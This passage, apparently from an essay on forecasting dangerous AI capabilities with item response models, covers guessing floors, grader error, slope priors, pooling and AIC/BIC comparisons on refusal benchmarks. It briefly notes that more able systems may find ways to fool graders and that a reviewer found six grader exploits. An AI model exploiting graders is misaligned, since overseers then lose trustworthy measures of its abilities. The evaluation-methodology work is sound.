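Suppose a question has a slope of 1 and a guessing floor of 25%, and today's best system would pass it 5% of the time without guessing. The system's recorded pass rate is then 29%, and at that point the log-odds of the recorded rate rise by only 0.17 per unit of ability. If ability grows by one unit a year (g = 1), the recorded rate reaches 50% after 2.25 years. An equal-slope forecast that ignores the floor gives 0.91 years, and a forecast that extends the measured slope gives 5.2. The equal-slope forecast is too early here, the reverse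 of its error for chained tasks.

Guessing matters for multiple-choice biology questions, and much less for a hacking task that requires the agent to recover a long secret string. A set that mixes the two formats is a poor candidate for equal slopes unless the fit includes each task's floor, the success rate expected from guessing alone.

A lenient grader also puts a floor under the recorded pass rate. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, a system with a true pass rate of 1% scores about 6%, and the recorded log-odds rise at a sixth of the true rate. A guessing floor can be worked out from the number of answer options, but finding a grader's error rate requires checking its decisions. The error rate may also rise with ability, because more able systems may find more ways to fool the grader, and this would make the recorded slope steeper.

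Automated checks don't catch every such fault. Before running any AI system, Wan and colleagues confirmed that each subtask's grader accepted the reference solution and rejected both an empty attempt and a deliberately corrupted solution. A reviewer then tried to trick the finished graders and found six exploits, which the team fixed.

Graders can also be too strict. In 18 of the 226 chains, no system passed in any attempt, and the graders for these chains checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution passed, so the chains were solvable, but the team left open whether the cause was the instructions or the systems' limits. If the instructions were the cause, the pass rate could stay near zero as ability rises, and a crossing date from either model would be meaningless. Evaluators should rule out this cause before they forecast when systems will pass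 a hazardous task that they all now fail.

Pooling tasks of different difficulty also flattens the curve, as the five-task benchmark showed earlier. If the tasks share a slope a and their difficulties are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, the pooled slope is approximately

a / √(1 + πa²s²/8)

The formula replaces the logistic curve with a normal curve that has the same steepness at 50%. Averaging normal curves over normally distributed difficulties gives a wider normal curve. With a task slope of 2 and a difficulty spread of 1.5, the pooled slope is about 0.94. Steeper tasks could not raise it above about 1.06, because when tasks are very steep, the spread of difficulties almost entirely determines the pooled slope.

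If ability grows by one unit a year, the pass rate on a single task with a slope of 2 rises from 5% to 50% in 1.47 years, while the average pass rate for this set takes about 2.9 years to rise by the same amount.

An analyst can estimate the spread of task difficulty beforehand from how long the tasks take people. Liu and colleagues found that this time increases 2.26-fold with each unit of difficulty. At that rate, if difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 units, a task one standard deviation harder than average takes people about 3.4 times as long as an average task.

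### Dropping the tasks that don't fit

If the design suggests unequal slopes, the analyst can estimate them or remove the tasks that cause them. Truong and Koyejo describe the two schools of thought behind these options.

The Rasch school holds that data count as measurement only if the slopes are equal. Its followers insist on specific objectivity, which means that comparisons don't depend on which questions are chosen. They think a question with an unusual slope measures something different from the others, and that adding a parameter for it hides the problem.

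The descriptive school holds that a statistical model should fit the data. No real test meets the Rasch conditions exactly, and throwing out questions loses information. Truong and Koyejo would test the fit and keep the simpler Rasch model where it is adequate.

Lewis sees a problem with each choice. With separate slopes, the tasks no longer share a unit of ability. But even a carefully selected set of equal-slope tasks would measure only the odds of answering its questions, which he calls "the right ruler for the wrong thing". He also points out that analysts who keep only the tasks that fit the Rasch model can't then cite the good fit as evidence for it.

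If a forecaster drops tasks, the dates for the remaining tasks may no longer represent the hazard. Suppose half the tasks in a set have one step and half have ten, all with a 5% pass rate today. With g = 1, the average pass rate for the full set reaches 50% after 2.2 years. If the forecaster drops the ten-step tasks because they are too steep, the date moves to 2.9 years, even though the dropped tasks would reach 50% after 1.6 years. Long attacks are the most likely to misfit and among the most worrying, so dropping tasks that misfit would tend to make the forecast too late.

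The rule also applies unevenly, because analysts drop only tasks with enough passes to reveal an unusual slope. A task that every system has failed shows no sign of one, so it stays in the set and receives the common slope without any test.

The Rasch school's argument for equal slopes is stronger for the tasks that define the ability scale than for the hazardous task. A forecaster can estimate abilities from tasks that plausibly share a slope, then place the hazardous task on that scale with its own slope. Comparisons between systems then do not depend on which of the scale's tasks each system attempted, and the forecast date for the hazardous task still reflects that task's slope. Because the growth rate describes progress on the tasks that define the scale, those tasks should resemble the hazardous task in subject and format.

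### Whether different tests share a curve shape

Separate slopes let the two-parameter model stretch or compress each task's curve, but every curve remains logistic. On each task, a rise from 27% to 50% must represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis objects that there is no reason to expect this of every benchmark, and that in practice some benchmarks' curves look more logistic than others. Without the shared shape, the data can only rank systems, not determine the distances in ability needed to fit a trend line.

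One reader replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. The essay itself offers a partial defence by distinguishing between using one shape for all benchmarks and assuming that they share one. The choice of shape makes little difference to the broad trend. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost equally good, with an R² of about 0.87 against 0.86. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* also obtained similar forecasts with an asymmetric curve.

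The defence works for trends based on moderate pass rates, but it is weaker for tasks that systems almost always fail. The four curves below are equally steep at a 50% pass rate, and ability grows by one unit a year.

| Shape of the curve | Wait from 5% to 50% | Wait from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.94 years | 6.91 years |
| Normal | 2.62 years | 4.93 years |
| Ten-step chain | 2.12 years | 3.52 years |
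| Straight line with cut-offs | 1.80 years | 2.00 years |

If a fit can't distinguish the first curve from the last, the wait from 0.1% is uncertain by a factor of more than three, even if the slope at 50% is known exactly.

Enough data can show which curve fits. Lewis gives the example of chess ratings, which moved from the normal to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Chess has a vast record of games between unequal players, but at a pass rate of 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts at a hazardous task to expect three passes. They would have to repeat this with several systems of known ability to trace the bottom of the curve. They could use fewer attempts by running the same systems on shortened versions of the task, or on its separate steps, where pass rates are high enough to measure.

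## Estimating separate slopes from few systems and mostly failed tasks

If a task's design doesn't determine its slope, the analyst has to estimate it from results, and AI evaluations provide few of them. On *CWE-bench*, a Rasch fit has 260 free parameters. A two-parameter fit would have 509, and would estimate each task's slope and difficulty from the results of eleven agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that human tests tend to have thousands of test-takers. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) consider even 100 people too few for a typical fit.

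For a hard task, even fewer systems help estimate the slope. Weak systems fail it every time, and the strong ones often have nearly the same ability, so their results give little information about how the pass rate changes with ability.

### Results that leave a slope undetermined

When every system fails a task, every slope fits the results equally well, because a high enough difficulty brings all the predicted pass rates close to zero whatever the slope.

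An outside estimate of the difficulty changes this a little. Suppose we estimate from human working times that a task's difficulty is two units above the best system's ability, and that system fails all eight attempts. The 95% upper limit on its pass rate is then 31%, which implies a slope of at least 0.39. A hundred failures would raise that minimum to 1.75. The failures set no upper limit on the slope, and the minimum depends on the accuracy of the difficulty estimate.

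The opposite problem arises when a task splits the systems perfectly, with every system above some ability passing and every system below it failing. The fit keeps improving as the curve gets closer to a vertical step, so the estimated slope grows without limit. Hazardous tasks are especially prone to this because the first system to pass one is often the best available, which makes the split perfect if every weaker system has failed.

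Repeated attempts don't necessarily help in estimating a task's slope. If the best system passes once in eight attempts and the others never pass, a line of any steepness can go through the best system's observed log-odds. The steeper the line, the closer its predictions for the weaker systems come to their observed 0%, so the best-fitting slope is infinite. With an infinite slope, the date formula gives a wait of zero, and the forecast would be that the task crosses every threshold at once.

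When a task has only one pass, the estimated slope can take almost any value, depending on which system passed. In the earlier example, three systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 had one pass in thirty attempts. The best-fitting slope is infinite if the strongest system passed, zero if the middle one did, and minus infinity if the weakest did. Even if the strongest system passed, the evidence for a steep slope is very weak, because the observed results are about half as likely with a slope of 0.5 as with an infinite slope.

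The fitting program reports a number even when a slope estimate diverges. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model without any restraint on the slopes, the program reached its iteration limit on most of their eight benchmarks. The value reported for a diverging slope in such a fit depends partly on when the program stopped.

Other programs don't allow negative slopes and set them to zero. Takayama and Shimizu did this in a fit to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions ended up with a slope of zero. On a task with zero slope, progress doesn't raise the pass rate, so it never crosses the threshold. Slopes slightly above zero are also a problem, because the program divides by the slope to calculate difficulty, and the result can be enormous.

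Hard questions seem prone to this. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and found that extremely difficult questions tended to get shallower slopes. Lucky guesses would produce the same pattern on a multiple-choice test, so the finding is poor evidence that AI systems improve slowly on hard agent tasks.

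Analysts often delete the tasks that cause these problems, even though a forecaster may still need to predict when systems will solve them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all systems gave the same result, and Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low pass rates.

### A rough calculation with two systems

Suppose two systems are one unit apart in ability, and evaluators observe that the weaker one passes a task 5% of the time and the stronger one 20%. The slope is the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in ability:

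a = (logit p₂ − logit p₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁) = (−1.39 + 2.94) / 1 = 1.56

If each system makes n attempts, the standard error of this slope is approximately

√(1/(n·p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n·p₂(1 − p₂))) / (θ₂ − θ₁)

At this slope, the stronger system's successors would take 1.39/(a·g) years to go from 20% to 50%, or 0.89 years if ability grows by one unit a year (g = 1).

| Attempts per system | Standard error | 95% interval for the slope | Wait from 20% to 50% |
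|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | −1.7 to 4.8 | 0.3 years to never |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 years |

The slope and the wait have the same range in the second row by coincidence. The ranges for the wait don't include the uncertainty in today's 20%. With 100 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, so those ranges should be somewhat wider.

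The first row is only a rough indication because the formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, and with ten attempts they don't. An observed pass rate of 5% isn't possible in ten attempts. A system with a true pass rate of 5% has a 60% chance of no passes at all, and for the two systems together, the estimated slope would be finite only about 36% of the time.

The slope estimate is much less precise when the systems have similar abilities. If the second system were only a quarter of a unit better than the first, the same slope would give it a pass rate of 7%. With 100 attempts by each system, the 95% interval for the slope would then run from −3.1 to 6.3. Frontier systems released within a few months of each other may well be this close in ability, so adding an older, weaker system that still passes occasionally can improve the estimate more than adding another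 new one.

The calculation also assumes that both systems lie exactly on the task's line. Real systems can fall above or below it, for example because one developer trained on similar material and another didn't. If systems' log-odds on the task scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.5, even unlimited attempts leave a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 for the slope. Takayama and Shimizu point out more generally that repeated queries reduce the noise in a system's results but don't add independent test-takers.

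### How many systems a slope needs

In simulations with 100 tasks and 25 to 1,000 systems, the error in estimated slopes and difficulties fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of systems. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many systems, but for frontier agents, most of those additional systems don't exist.

A leaderboard has fewer independent systems than entries, because many entries are variants of the same base model. On one MMLU subject, Takayama and Shimizu found that systems derived from Mistral's models mostly formed a separate band, with a different relation between average score and estimated ability. Takayama and Shimizu's standard errors allow for dependence among one system's results but assume that different systems are independent. If several of the systems are closely related, the true uncertainty is larger than the reported one.

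Small samples make slope estimates noisy and exaggerate the largest ones. *Estimability before accuracy* simulated classroom tests in which no question had a true slope above about 2.

| Test-takers | Average largest fitted slope | Typical error in a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.77 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2.64 | 0.36 |

These figures leave out runs in which the fit gave no admissible solution, which were far more common with 40 test-takers. A fitted slope of 5.77 would make the predicted wait about a third as long as a slope of 2 would. A forecaster asking which task in a set will cross first is therefore likely to pick one whose slope the fit has overestimated.

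*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) provides similar evidence from AI systems. It used fitted task parameters to measure how alike pairs of prompts are, and repeated the fit on different groups of systems. With only 18 systems available, the similarities from different groups correlated at 0.92 on the most stable benchmark and 0.30 on the least stable.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the estimation methods directly. They took realistic task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated results under three common item response models. Since they had set the true values themselves, they could check what each method recovered. They compared four methods:

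- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random sets of plausible parameter values
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same calculation
- a neural network with one branch for systems and another for tasks

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and task-level estimates if there were few systems or their abilities weren't normally distributed. This is a problem for forecasters because slopes are task-level estimates, and an analyst with thousands of tasks may have to use one of the methods that scale.

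Perfect splits can be common when abilities are clustered rather than normally distributed. Suppose five older systems have an ability of −1 and five newer ones have an ability of 2. On a task with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5, the older systems pass 5% of the time and the newer ones 95%. With one attempt each, there is a 62% chance of a perfect split, in which all the older systems fail and all the newer ones pass, and the estimated slope would then be infinite.

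### Priors on slopes

The standard remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible different slopes are before the analyst sees the results. The fitted slopes then depend on both the prior and the results, so an extreme estimate requires strong evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior on slopes, under which the logarithm of the slope has a bell-shaped distribution. This rules out negative slopes and makes very large ones unlikely. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use normal priors on system and task parameters for the same reason, and report the single most probable set of values.

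A prior can stabilise a slope estimate without adding much knowledge about the task. In the earlier example of three systems with one pass in thirty attempts, the estimate is infinite if the pass belongs to the strongest system. A log-normal prior with a median slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm brings it down to about 1.1. The resulting forecast date is reasonable, but nearly all of it comes from the prior. For a task that no system has passed, the slope estimate is essentially determined by the prior.

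The prior is still useful when there are enough systems to check it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their AI systems into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately. They took the 25 tasks with the steepest slopes in the first half and measured how much of that steepness remained in the second, averaging over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Slope retained without priors | Slope retained with priors |
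|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

These slopes are for refusing harmful requests rather than for capability, but the statistical problem is the same. If slopes estimated from the first half of the systems implied a wait of one year for a typical steep AdvBench task, those from the second half would imply about 3.6 years without priors and 1.5 years with them. The cohort had up to 192 systems, so each half was much larger than the set of agents that usually attempt a long hazardous task.

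High retention doesn't show that the slopes are accurate, though. A prior pulls the estimates from both halves towards the same center, so they agree more even if that center is wrong. Forcing all slopes to be equal would give perfect retention. An analyst therefore can't choose the strength of a prior by maximising retention and has to check predictions on results that the fit didn't use.

### Partial pooling

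With a fixed prior, the analyst chooses the typical slope and the spread. Partial pooling estimates them from all the tasks together and then pulls each task's slope towards the typical value. If the typical slope is ā, the spread of true slopes is τ (as a standard deviation), and a task's own estimate â has standard error SE, the pooled slope is approximately

ā + w(â − ā), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

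The weight w is the fraction of the task's estimated departure from the typical slope that the model keeps. It is large if the true slopes differ widely or the task has plenty of data, and small otherwise. At one extreme, τ is zero and every task gets the same slope, as in the Rasch model. At the other, τ grows without limit, w approaches 1, and each task keeps its own estimate, as in the unrestrained two-parameter model.

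The next table shows the formula's results for the two-system example, with a typical slope of 1 and an unpooled estimate of 1.56. Each wait is the time for the success rate to rise from 20% to 50% with g = 1.

| Spread τ | Slope, 10 attempts each | Wait | Slope, 100 attempts each | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Rasch) | 1.00 | 1.39 years | 1.00 | 1.39 years |
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.37 years | 1.10 | 1.26 years |
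| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.32 years | 1.27 | 1.09 years |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.21 years | 1.44 | 0.96 years |
| Unlimited | 1.56 | 0.89 years | 1.56 | 0.89 years |

With ten attempts per system, the pooled slope stays close to the Rasch value unless slopes vary a great deal.

With estimation errors this large, equal slopes can give better forecasts even if the true slopes differ. If true slopes have a spread of 0.5 around the typical value, using the typical slope for every task gives a typical error of 0.5. Estimating each task's slope separately gives an error of 0.52 with 100 attempts per system, which is no better, and a far larger error with ten attempts. Partial pooling reduces the error to 0.36 with 100 attempts per system, provided the analyst knows the spread.

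Estimating the spread of the slopes requires separating real differences from noise. If the unpooled slopes have a standard deviation of 0.7 and each has a standard error of 0.52, the real spread is about √(0.7² − 0.52²), or 0.47. A full Bayesian fit gives the spread its own prior, called a hyperprior, and estimates it together with all the other parameters.

With little data, the hyperprior can distort the slope estimates. König, Spoden and Frey (2022), in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, examine a pooled model designed to avoid "unintended shrinkage", in which the fit pulls slopes together more than the analyst intended. Earlier work had tested the model with only one kind of hyperprior, so they simulated several kinds under a wide range of data conditions. *HBMIRT*, which provides pooled versions of both models for SAS, argues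 that such priors make the models usable with rather small samples and that researchers may underuse them. For AI data, it would be sensible to refit the model with two or three hyperpriors and check whether the crossing date changes.

Pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance marks a task out as steeper or shallower than the rest. This is doubtful for hazardous tasks. Chains of independent steps are steeper than single steps at low pass rates, so pooling the two would pull the chains' slopes too low and make their dates too late. The analyst can instead let the typical slope depend on the design:

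ln aᵢ = μ + γxᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a feature of task i, such as the logarithm of the number of steps its grader requires, γ is the effect of that feature, and eᵢ is how far the task departs from the prediction based on that feature. The easier tasks can then help estimate the slope of a long task that systems rarely pass, as long as the easier tasks vary enough in length to estimate γ.

For a task with no passes, a pooled fit gives a range of plausible slopes based on the other tasks. If the logarithms of those slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 around a typical slope of 1, 95% of the slopes lie between about 0.38 and 2.7. With g = 1, a pass rate known to be 5% would then take between 1.1 and 7.8 years to reach 50%. The range would be wider if the pass rate were known only to be low.

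### Counts and pass rates instead of single scores

Another remedy is to fit the model to the number of passes and attempts. If a system passes 3 of 40 attempts, the fit should use both numbers instead of recording a single fail. The natural choice is a binomial likelihood, which gives the probability of 3 passes in 40 attempts at the model's predicted pass rate. This likelihood gives a rate based on 200 attempts more weight than one based on eight. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits a Rasch model this way because its systems attempt each task several times, and the two-parameter model can use the same likelihood.

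Truong and colleagues use the pass rate itself. Their method, Beta-IRT, treats each observed rate as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and sets the distribution's mean to the model's prediction. They tested it in simulations with 100 questions and 2 to 128 test-takers. For the Rasch model, pass rates from two test-takers recovered the questions' difficulties almost perfectly, while single pass/fail scores needed at least 64 test-takers for comparable accuracy. For the two-parameter model, the typical error with pass rates stayed below 0.7 at every number of test-takers, and single scores came close to that only at 128.

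These results don't carry over to most agent tasks. The simulated pass rates had random errors of one percentage point, which takes about 2,500 attempts to achieve at a 50% pass rate. With eight attempts, the error is about 18 points. The simulation therefore compared almost exact pass rates with single attempts, and its systems had no quirks. The two-parameter model's error of 0.7 isn't small either. The true slopes in the simulation had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an error of that size in the slopes would exceed their actual spread.

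Truong and colleagues also ran an experiment on real systems, using 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question. Despite the many attempts, they made the Rasch model their main analysis, because only eight systems were available to calibrate the questions and the two-parameter model typically needs more test-takers.

They also estimated abilities on the easier half of each benchmark and predicted scores on the harder half, with low error in most cases. This resembles forecasting a hard task, but the parameters of the harder questions were estimated from the results of other systems that had already attempted them. They acknowledge that the method needs such results in advance. It therefore cannot calibrate a task on which every system scores 0%.

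Pass rates of exactly zero are also a problem, since the logarithm of the Beta density is generally infinite there. An analyst would have to raise each zero slightly, and the size of the increase would affect the slope. Modelling counts avoids this, because zero passes in eight attempts is an ordinary binomial outcome. Truong and colleagues list a combination of the Beta and binomial distributions as future work, which would suit hazardous tasks better and could allow for systems that scatter around the line.

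Takayama and Shimizu combine counts with the probabilities that language models assign to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question. In their simulations, adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 with pass/fail records improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 pass/fail systems. But adding pass/fail systems to 100 with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the fit gave the noisier pass/fail records equal weight.

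The two kinds of record also disagreed on real data. For 22 systems with both, the recorded accuracy tended to be higher than the average probability of the correct answer, largely because a system that always picks its most likely answer can be right every time while giving the correct answer a probability of only 60%. Such probabilities are rarely available for long agent tasks, but pass rates that evaluators collected with different prompts, tools or sampling settings may not be comparable either.

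### More attempts on hard tasks

Running more attempts helps most where the pass rate is low but above zero. The information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at the extremes. The table gives the number of attempts needed to reduce the standard error of one system's log-odds to 0.5.

| True pass rate | Attempts needed |
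|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 5% | 84 |
| 1% | 404 |
| 0.1% | 4,004 |

An evaluation that gives every task eight attempts therefore gives the least information about the hardest ones. Moving attempts from tasks in the middle of the range to tasks with a few passes would be more efficient, even if it made the ability estimates slightly less precise. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* checks its data with a similar quantity, the average of 4p(1 − p) over tasks and over systems, and all its benchmarks pass this check. A forecaster should look at the value for the hazardous task, since the average can be good even if that task contributes almost nothing.

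The choice of systems for the extra attempts also matters. Suppose evaluators can run another 100 attempts in the earlier example, where two systems pass 5% and 20% of the time, with 100 attempts each. If they divide the new attempts equally, the 95% interval for the slope narrows to 0.7 to 2.4. If they instead use them all on an older system one unit weaker than the 5% system, which would pass about 1% of the time, the interval is 0.8 to 2.3. The third system improves precision only slightly, but it also lets evaluators check whether the pass rates lie on a line, which is impossible with two systems.

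Older systems can help estimate a task's slope only while developers keep them available, so evaluators who expect to forecast when systems will pass a task should run it on several generations early. If only two or three systems pass, even a pooled slope will be mostly an assumption, and the analyst may do better to fix the slope at several values and report the forecast date for each.

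## Comparing the fits: likelihood tests, AIC, BIC and hold-out tests

The two-parameter model always fits a set of results at least as well as the Rasch model, because it can reproduce the Rasch fit by setting all its slopes equal. A closer fit is therefore not by itself evidence that the slopes differ. A fair comparison has to allow for the extra parameters, and the standard ways of doing this can lead to opposite conclusions.

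### What each criterion measures

The criteria use the log-likelihood ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed results. Let ℓ₁ be its value for the Rasch model, ℓ₂ its value for the two-parameter model, and m the number of extra slopes, which is one fewer than the number of tasks.

The likelihood-ratio test uses the statistic

2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

If all the true slopes are equal and there are enough systems, this statistic averages about m, with a standard deviation of √(2m). A much higher value is evidence that some slopes differ. It doesn't show that the differences are large, or that the estimated slopes are accurate.

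The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of two points for each of the k estimated parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new results from the same kind of systems on the same tasks, and a lower value is better. The two-parameter model has the lower AIC if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2m.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty that grows with the number of independent observations, n:

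BIC = k ln n − 2ℓ

BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation of which model is more probable given the data. It penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are at least 8 observations.

Cross-validation replaces the penalty with a direct test: the analyst fits each model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. The Bayesian leave-one-out score does this for one unit at a time:

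Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the data from unit i and y₋ᵢ is all the other data. Refitting the model for every unit is slow, so programs usually approximate the score by reweighting a single fit. The analyst must decide what counts as a unit. *Autoencoded sparse Bayesian in-IRT factorization, calibration, and amortized inference* (2022), which analyzes a questionnaire on work disability, leaves out whole people instead of single answers, because one person's answers depend on each other. The equivalent for AI is to leave out a whole system, or every system built on the same base model.

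### Equal slopes on eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two models on each of their eight benchmarks. The AIC and BIC columns below give the Rasch value minus the two-parameter value, so a positive number favors separate slopes. The gain is the likelihood-ratio statistic per extra slope, calculated here from their AIC differences and task counts.

| Benchmark | Extra slopes | Gain per extra slope | AIC difference | BIC difference |
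|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 519 | 3.9 | +1005 | −632 |
| HarmBench | 295 | 4.1 | +615 | −304 |
| SORRY-Bench | 437 | 4.5 | +1088 | −280 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 801 | 3.1 | +903 | −1560 |
| AHB | 675 | 2.9 | +578 | −1539 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,317 | 2.6 | +787 | −3319 |
| Health-ORSC | 199 | 5.8 | +748 | +125 |
| TruthfulQA | 816 | 2.6 | +460 | −2089 |

The likelihood-ratio test rejects equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. AIC also favors separate slopes on all eight, but BIC favors equal slopes on seven.

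On AdvBench, AIC favors separate slopes but BIC favors equal slopes, because BIC penalizes each extra slope more. Separate slopes for the 520 tasks add 519 parameters and give a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,043. AIC's penalty is 2 × 519, or 1,038, which leaves +1,005. The BIC figures imply an n of about 173 systems, so BIC's penalty is 519 × ln 173, or about 2,675, which leaves −632.

Five of these eight benchmarks reward a system for refusing harmful requests, and the other three cover over-refusal, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. None measures hazardous skill, so the results show how the criteria behave on real AI data but not whether hacking or biology tasks have equal slopes.

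### The spread of slopes that each penalty requires

The gain per extra slope has a useful interpretation. If τ is the real spread of the slopes and SE is the typical error in estimating one, the gain is approximately

1 + τ²/SE²

With no real spread in the slopes, the gain is 1, all of it from overfitting. AIC's threshold of 2 corresponds to τ = SE, so AIC favors separate slopes if their real spread is larger than the error in estimating them. Above the same point, separate estimates are also more accurate than one typical slope for every task. BIC's threshold of about 5.1 requires a real spread roughly twice the estimation error.

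On AdvBench, the gain of 3.9 implies a spread about 1.7 times the error, which is between the two thresholds. The Rasch model has the better BIC there, but the slopes could still differ enough to change a forecast.

### Counting systems or responses

The 173 systems gave about 90,000 responses on AdvBench. Using the number of responses as n would raise the BIC penalty to 11.4 points per slope and change the difference from −632 to about −3,900. On Health-ORSC, the one benchmark where BIC favors separate slopes, the difference would go from +125 to about −930, so BIC would favor equal slopes on all eight benchmarks.

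The number of systems is the better choice here because the penalty for a parameter should reflect how much data bears on it. Each system answered each task once, so only 173 of the 90,000 responses bear directly on any one slope. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use the number of systems.

Repeated attempts make n harder to choose. If nine systems attempt a task 40 times each, the task's slope is estimated from 360 attempts but only nine systems. The appropriate n is close to 360 if a system's attempts are independent once its ability is known, and closer to nine if each system has a lasting strength or weakness on that task.

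### Is it right to discount BIC?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the two-parameter model even though BIC favors the Rasch model. They argue that BIC does so only because it heavily penalizes the hundreds of extra slopes. They add that equal slopes contradict the fitted values, which vary by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. Equal slopes would also, they argue, remove the weighting they use to select informative tasks.

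The first argument describes how BIC works but doesn't show that its penalty is too large. They also cite BIC when it supports their choice, noting that it never favors a model with more parameters than the two-parameter model. The third argument is about convenience.

The spread of fitted slopes would be strong evidence for separate slopes if it were real, but noise alone can produce much of it. Suppose every task had a true slope of 1 and 170 systems had normally distributed abilities with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of a fitted slope would be about 0.2 on a task that half the systems pass and 0.4 on a task that 5% pass. Among several hundred tasks with a 5% pass rate, fitted slopes would range from about zero to above 2. The likelihood-ratio statistic is better evidence than the spread because we can compare it with the value that noise would produce.

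A stronger objection to BIC is that it implies a very wide prior on each task's slope. The prior contains roughly as much information as one system provides. If data from 170 systems give a slope to within 0.2, data from one system would give it to within about 2.6. BIC therefore compares equal slopes with a two-parameter model whose prior makes slopes of −1 and 4 both quite plausible. Few analysts would hold that prior for tasks whose typical slope is 1.

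Partial pooling provides a more reasonable alternative, because it estimates the spread from the data. With a gain of L per slope, the Bayesian comparison then favors separate slopes by approximately

m(L − 1 − ln L)

on the same scale as BIC. For AdvBench this gives about +800 instead of −632, and the result is positive on all eight benchmarks. The approximation assumes bell-shaped errors in the slopes, so it is unreliable for slopes that diverge. Still, it supports the decision of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues to reject equal slopes, though for a different reason from theirs.

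### A check on AIC's penalty

AIC can also penalize extra parameters too little. In a separate analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with up to four dimensions of ability to all eight benchmarks together, using the 134 systems with complete scores. AIC kept improving with every added dimension, which is why they say an out-of-sample score is needed.

Their one-dimensional fit is a two-parameter model with 10,110 parameters in total. Its log-likelihood was −266,294 on the data used to fit it and −281,521 in five-fold cross-validation over systems. AIC's penalty of 2 points per parameter corresponds to an expected fall in log-likelihood of one per parameter between the fitted data and new data. Here the fall was 1.5 per parameter, so the penalty should have been about 3 points.

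With a penalty of 3 points, separate slopes would stay ahead on five of the eight benchmarks, though only narrowly on Do-Not-Answer, and would fall behind on AHB, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA. The adjustment is rough because a single ability describes the combined benchmarks poorly, and poor fit itself increases the loss. It is also rough because each fold used only four-fifths of the systems.

The smaller gains also warrant caution because some of the systems are related. If every system had a copy that gave identical answers, the likelihood-ratio statistic would double without any new information, and noise alone would produce a gain of 2. The 192 systems include 36 from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral, and systems from the same developer aren't fully independent, though they aren't copies.

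### Refusals in ten languages

On another safety dataset, AIC and BIC both favor separate slopes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested whether AI systems refuse 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran 61 configurations of 16 base systems, mostly the same systems at different sampling settings, and collected ten responses for each prompt in each language. The margin was 29,563 points on AIC and 25,638 on BIC.

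The gain per extra slope was about 96, far above the 2.6 to 5.8 on the eight benchmarks. This could happen even if the slopes vary no more here, because each slope is estimated from about 6,100 responses. The estimation error is therefore much smaller, and the same real spread in slopes produces a larger gain.

The BIC figures imply that Zhang and colleagues set n to the number of responses, about 1.9 million. This raises the penalty to 14.5 points per slope, still far below the gain of 96. The gain is less certain, because the calculation treats repeated responses as independent. If all of a base system's responses to a prompt in one language were copies of each other, the data would amount to 160 responses per slope and the gain would shrink to about 2.5, which is above AIC's threshold but below BIC's. The responses do vary, so the right figure is between 2.5 and 96.

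The two models gave very similar ability estimates, with a correlation of 0.977, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rankings don't depend on the choice between them. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't extend to crossing dates.

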